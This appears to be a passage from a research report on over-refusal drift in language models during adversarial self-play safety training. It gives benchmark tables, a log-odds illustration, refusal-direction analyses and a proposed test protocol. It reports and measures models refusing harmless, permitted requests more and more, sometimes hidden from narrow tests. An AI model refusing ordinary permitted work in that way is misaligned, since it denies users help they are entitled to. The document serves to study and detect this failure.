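| Low | Low | Return faster than in the control | Hidden |
| Low | Rising | – | Hidden |
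| Rising | Rising | – | Visible, with an anchor that is too weak |

The closest published case of hidden drift may be Xue and colleagues' Llama 3. After reinforcement learning, it still answered ordinary requests but refused nearly all of OR-Bench-Hard. However, it is unclear whether its harmless data acted as an anchor.

### An illustration with two kinds of request

Suppose a model refuses a plain request with log-odds b and a borderline request with log-odds b + w, where b is general reluctance and w is the extra reluctance that alarming wording causes. At the start, w is zero and the model refuses 2 percent of both kinds of request, so b is about −3.9. Each step of safety training adds 0.02 to both b and w.

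The next case adds an anchor made of helpful answers to plain requests. If the model refuses plain requests with probability p, the likelihood loss lowers b by λp per step. With λ at 1, this cancels the reward's upward push on b when p is 0.02, so b stays constant. But the anchor data contains no alarming wording, so w keeps rising and reaches 4 after 200 steps. The log-odds of refusing a borderline request are then about 0.1, a refusal rate of 53 percent.

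| After 200 steps | Plain requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 53% | 98% |
| Plain answers, λ = 1 | 2% | 53% |
| Plain answers, λ = 4 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Borderline answers, λ = 1 | 2% | 2% |

The plain anchor does help with borderline requests, but making it stronger only buys time. Quadrupling λ lowers b by about 1.4, and w makes up that difference in 70 steps. Borderline answers work better because each one pushes down both b and w. (The illustration leaves out harmful requests, which a lower w might make the model more willing to answer.)

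Suppose the developers remove the plain anchor of strength 1 after 200 steps and train for 50 more. Plain refusals rise from 2 to 5 percent, as they do in the first 50 steps of a run without an anchor. Borderline refusals reach 89 percent, compared with 13 percent at that point in the control run. Developers who tested only plain requests would wrongly conclude that the anchor had prevented drift throughout the model.

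The sampling temperature also affects what a test can detect. Liu and colleagues ran their safety tests at temperature zero, so the model always wrote its most probable next token. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, such a test would find no refusals of borderline requests in this illustration until step 195, and only refusals after that. Real requests vary, so the change would be more gradual, but a single answer at temperature zero still can't distinguish a request the model would refuse 1 percent of the time from one it would refuse 45 percent of the time.

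### Self-RedTeam's results on harmless requests

Liu and colleagues measured benign compliance on WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts and on XSTest. These are the percentages that each model answered before training, after self-play, and after self-play with supervised examples:

| Model | WildJailbreak: start | Self-play | With SFT | XSTest: start | Self-play | With SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
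| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.2 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 87.2 | 93.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.2 | 91.8 | 80.6 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 92.0 |

Self-play alone lowered WildJailbreak compliance in all five models. Adding supervised examples recovered about 40 to 75 percent of the drop in the four models that started with intact safety training, but lowered compliance further in the abliterated Llama. The 80.6 figure averages eight copies that varied by ±7.1 points, so the 11-point fall is probably not chance. The examples also lowered this model's compliance by five points when it trained on fixed prompts, so the live attacker can't be the whole cause.

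On XSTest, the examples didn't raise compliance in any model. This alone isn't evidence of hidden drift, because self-play had already raised XSTest compliance in the four ordinary models and left no loss to repair. With the examples added, those four still answered more of XSTest than they had before training. (In a separate comparison in the same paper, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did gain from the examples, but only by four requests out of 250.)

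The two sets also differ in how close they are to the anchor. Half of the anchor's prompts and all of the game's seeds come from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak test prompts come from a different part of the collection, but they probably share subjects and phrasing with the training prompts. XSTest comes from an outside source, but it is easy for many current models. Liu and colleagues used only the toxic prompts from OR-Bench, so there are no results on its harder harmless requests.

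### Better judgement or more willingness?

A rise in compliance may mean that the model has become better at recognising harmless requests, or simply that it has become more willing to answer anything in disguise. Attack success on disguised harmful prompts helps to tell these apart. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence, offers a simple measure:

separation = z(share of harmless prompts answered) − z(attack success rate)

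where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that responds to both kinds of prompt in the same way has a separation of zero. If a model becomes more willing across the board, both terms rise together and the separation stays roughly the same.

Applied to Liu and colleagues' WildJailbreak results, the formula gives:

| Model | Start | Self-play | Self-play + SFT |
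|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Self-play improved separation in every model. The supervised examples changed separation much less, and in the ordinary models they mainly made the defender more likely to answer disguised prompts, both harmful and benign. The recovered compliance is useful, but most of it seems to come from a lower threshold for answering, which also explains why attacks succeeded more often. In the abliterated Llama, the supervised examples raised the threshold.

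These estimates are rough because one or two prompts can change z a good deal when compliance is near 99 percent, and because attack success counts only harmful responses, not all answers. But chance variation between runs follows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues compared two anchored copies. One answered 80.8 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful responses to 26.2 percent of the harmful ones. The other's figures were 84.4 and 33.2 percent. Their separations are almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.4.

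### Why one benchmark is not enough

One of the largest falls in compliance in these experiments appears on WildJailbreak but not on XSTest. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without the reasoning template, it answered only 52.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts but 98.5 percent of XSTest's, which was higher than before training. Llama trained with latent adversarial training showed the reverse pattern, answering 82.4 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts but only 0.4 percent of XSTest's.

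Paulus and colleagues attribute such gaps to XSTest measuring over-refusal triggered by words, while WildJailbreak measures over-refusal triggered by the structure of a prompt. They found similar gaps in other defences. LifelongSA, which trains an attacker and a defender in turn, answered 59.2 percent of XSTest's harmless requests and 11.2 percent of WildJailbreak's. The figures for Circuit Breaker were 82.4 and 48.4 percent.

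Little of the recovery in the Llama results is due to the anchor. Adding the template raised WildJailbreak compliance from 52.8 to 85.2 percent, about four fifths of the total gain, and adding the supervised examples then raised it to 93.6 percent. In the abliterated Llama, the template raised compliance from 47.0 to 91.8 percent, and the examples then lowered it.

A run with supervised examples but no template would be more informative, because the two models trained without the template had the most drift for an anchor to repair. Liu and colleagues don't appear to have done this run, although one passage in their paper seems to describe it. The supervised examples would need to leave out the written reasoning so that they don't reintroduce the template.

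### An independent test of Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam as a baseline for AdvGame. For Qwen, they used the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had released. After training, it answered 98.4 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 100 percent, and 82.8 percent of XSTest's, up from 82.4 percent. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate barely fell. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Qwen's win rate fell by over a third when training left out the supervised examples, so the released model was almost certainly trained with them. Its answer rates are therefore good independent evidence that the anchored Qwen drifted little on either set.

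For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the public code, and it refused far more:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Abliterated Llama | Retrained Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | 98.8 | 99.6 | 72.8 |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 84.4 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | 69.3 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 71.7 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 13.1 |

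Their description of the baselines doesn't mention the supervised examples, and the scores are conflicting evidence. On MMLU and BBH, the retrained model scores much closer to the abliterated Llama than to the ordinary one. Self-RedTeam hardly changed MMLU scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the retrained model may have started from the abliterated Llama.

If it did, its AlpacaEval win rate fell by about half. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the abliterated Llama lost 45 percent of its win rate without the examples and 15 percent with them, which suggests that the retrained copy was trained without them. But the copy's compliance of 72.8 percent is closer to the 80.6 percent they found with the examples than to the 91.8 percent without. The copy shows that Self-RedTeam's code can produce a model with serious over-refusal, but not whether an anchor failed to prevent it. Either way,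 the drift wasn't hidden, since compliance fell on both sets.

### Drift in longer runs

A short run may end before slow drift becomes visible. Liu and colleagues stopped training at 200 steps, and nobody has published results for an anchored defender trained for much longer. The nearest evidence is InstructGPT's double-length run, in which three small models' reading scores fell slightly below GPT-3's even with pretraining text mixed in.

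Those models were not learning to refuse, so this is evidence only that an anchor's protection can weaken as training continues. Ouyang and colleagues saw no benefit from the extra training, so they had little reason to continue. Developers may have more reason to continue safety training against an attacker that keeps producing new prompts, so a test that covers only the first few hundred steps could be misleading.

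### Looking for refusal inside the model

If an anchor changes only what a model writes, traces of drift may remain in its activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to each token. Much of the research on this uses a refusal direction:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Researchers can measure the angle between r before training and r after training. They can also remove r from the activations while the model responds and see whether the model stops refusing. No published study appears to have tracked these measurements through online safety training with and without an anchor, but several have made them in related settings.

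Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two kinds of replay in supervised training. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In each stage they mixed in the same 500 WildJailbreak examples, made up of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 disguised harmless prompts with helpful answers. One version trained on the written responses, while the other was trained to match the original model's next-token scores on them.

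On Mistral, training on the responses lowered attack success by 51.1 points from the original model's level but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4 points. Matching the scores lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised refusals by 5.1. The helpful answers didn't keep the model from refusing harmless requests drawn from another source, at least when refusals outnumbered those answers by more than two to one. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so they didn't reveal the rise in refusals.

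The internal measurements weren't a reliable warning either. In Mistral, the refusal direction moved further in the version trained on the responses, even though far fewer attacks succeeded against that version. In Llama, most refusals remained after the researchers removed the direction, so something else in the model was producing them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that an unchanged refusal direction is not a reliable sign of safe behaviour. The same caution should apply to over-refusal.

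*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also supports this. It compares released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, from supervised training through preference training to reinforcement learning. The direction after the supervised stage stayed closely aligned with the final one. But in the illustration above, b and w could both rise without r rotating, if training moved borderline requests further along r or lowered the point on r at which the model refuses. Recording where borderline requests fall on r, between typical harmless prompts and typical harmful ones, would be more useful.

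*RefusalGuard* (2026) also treats movement of the prompts and movement of the refusal directions as separate things. It describes refusal with several directions instead of one, and measures their change as

drift = 1 − (1/k) × ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*

B₀ holds k perpendicular directions from before training, and Bₜ holds k from step t. The last factor sums the overlap between the two sets, so drift is 0 if they span the same space and 1 if those spaces are perpendicular. Another test is whether the old direction still affects refusal. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added the refusal vector from an earlier checkpoint to the activations of later models, and the vector kept its effect after most training methods. If the effect disappears, the direction may have rotated, or the model may no longer respond to this kind of steering.

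In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations at one token whether a model will refuse. On harmful prompts, several poorly aligned reasoning models had high refusal scores for most of their reasoning, but the scores dropped sharply just before the answer. A model can therefore have a strong internal tendency to refuse that doesn't carry through to its answer. An anchor might similarly suppress refusals of harmless requests only in the answer, leaving a strong tendency to refuse in the reasoning.

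The probe would need different training data to measure over-refusal. Yin and colleagues took their refusals from a set of harmful prompts and their normal responses from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly detect dangerous subjects rather than refusal itself. Developers should train it on borderline requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

Some of the change in these measurements is noise. *AnchorRep* (2026) recomputed a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B with five random seeds and found cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Using fewer refusal templates with different wording lowered the similarity to 0.85. Developers should therefore use the same prompts and templates at every checkpoint. Circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, are less stable. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that a single checkpoint can contain several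 refusal circuits and that they change gradually during supervised safety training, so a changed circuit is weak evidence of drift.

### A test protocol

A proper test needs several kinds of run from the same starting model, with the same prompts and reward:

| Run | Anchor | What to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | How much refusals rise without help |
| Plain anchor, at three strengths | Answers to ordinary requests | Whether protection extends beyond similar requests |
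| Borderline anchor | Answers to borderline requests | Whether wider coverage stops the drift |
| Removal | Plain anchor, until halfway | Whether refusals return, and how fast |
| Removal control | Plain anchor throughout | What would have happened without removal |

Before training, developers should fix test sets of requests that the model will not see during training. These should include ordinary requests, requests with alarming words, harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and borderline requests from a source that supplied neither the anchor nor the training prompts. Each borderline request should have a harmful counterpart so that developers can measure separation as well as compliance. If the two models' results are independent, a set needs about 640 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 95 to 91 percent, while XSTest has only 250 safe requests.

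To estimate how likely the model is to refuse each request, the developers should sample many responses at the temperature that users will get. If the model answers directly, they can also add up the probabilities of common refusal openings, which reveals changes too small to appear in samples. If it reasons first, they have to sample the reasoning before adding up these probabilities at the start of the answer.

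When comparing several anchor strengths, the most useful number to plot is the log-odds of refusing borderline requests minus the log-odds of refusing plain ones. In the illustration, this difference is w, and it reaches 4 after 200 steps whether the plain anchor has a strength of 1 or 4. If a stronger anchor lowers both refusal rates but the difference keeps growing at the same speed, the anchor is not acting on the cause of the drift.

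The learning rate can spoil the removal comparison. In Self-RedTeam, it falls to about a third of its starting value by step 200. If the developers removed the anchor then, refusals would return slowly and the result would look like prevention. A constant learning rate in all the runs avoids this. The developers should also clear the optimiser's running averages at the halfway point in both the removal run and its control, so that old anchor gradients don't carry over.

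Testing this requires several seeds per setting, because compliance varied by ±7.1 points between copies of the anchored, abliterated Llama. If that figure is a standard deviation and other models vary as much, detecting a ten-point difference takes about eight runs per setting.

The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute at this scale. Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. Five settings with eight full runs each, plus the second halves of eight removal runs and eight controls, would take just under 600 chip-hours before testing, while a single full-length run of AdvGame can take 768.
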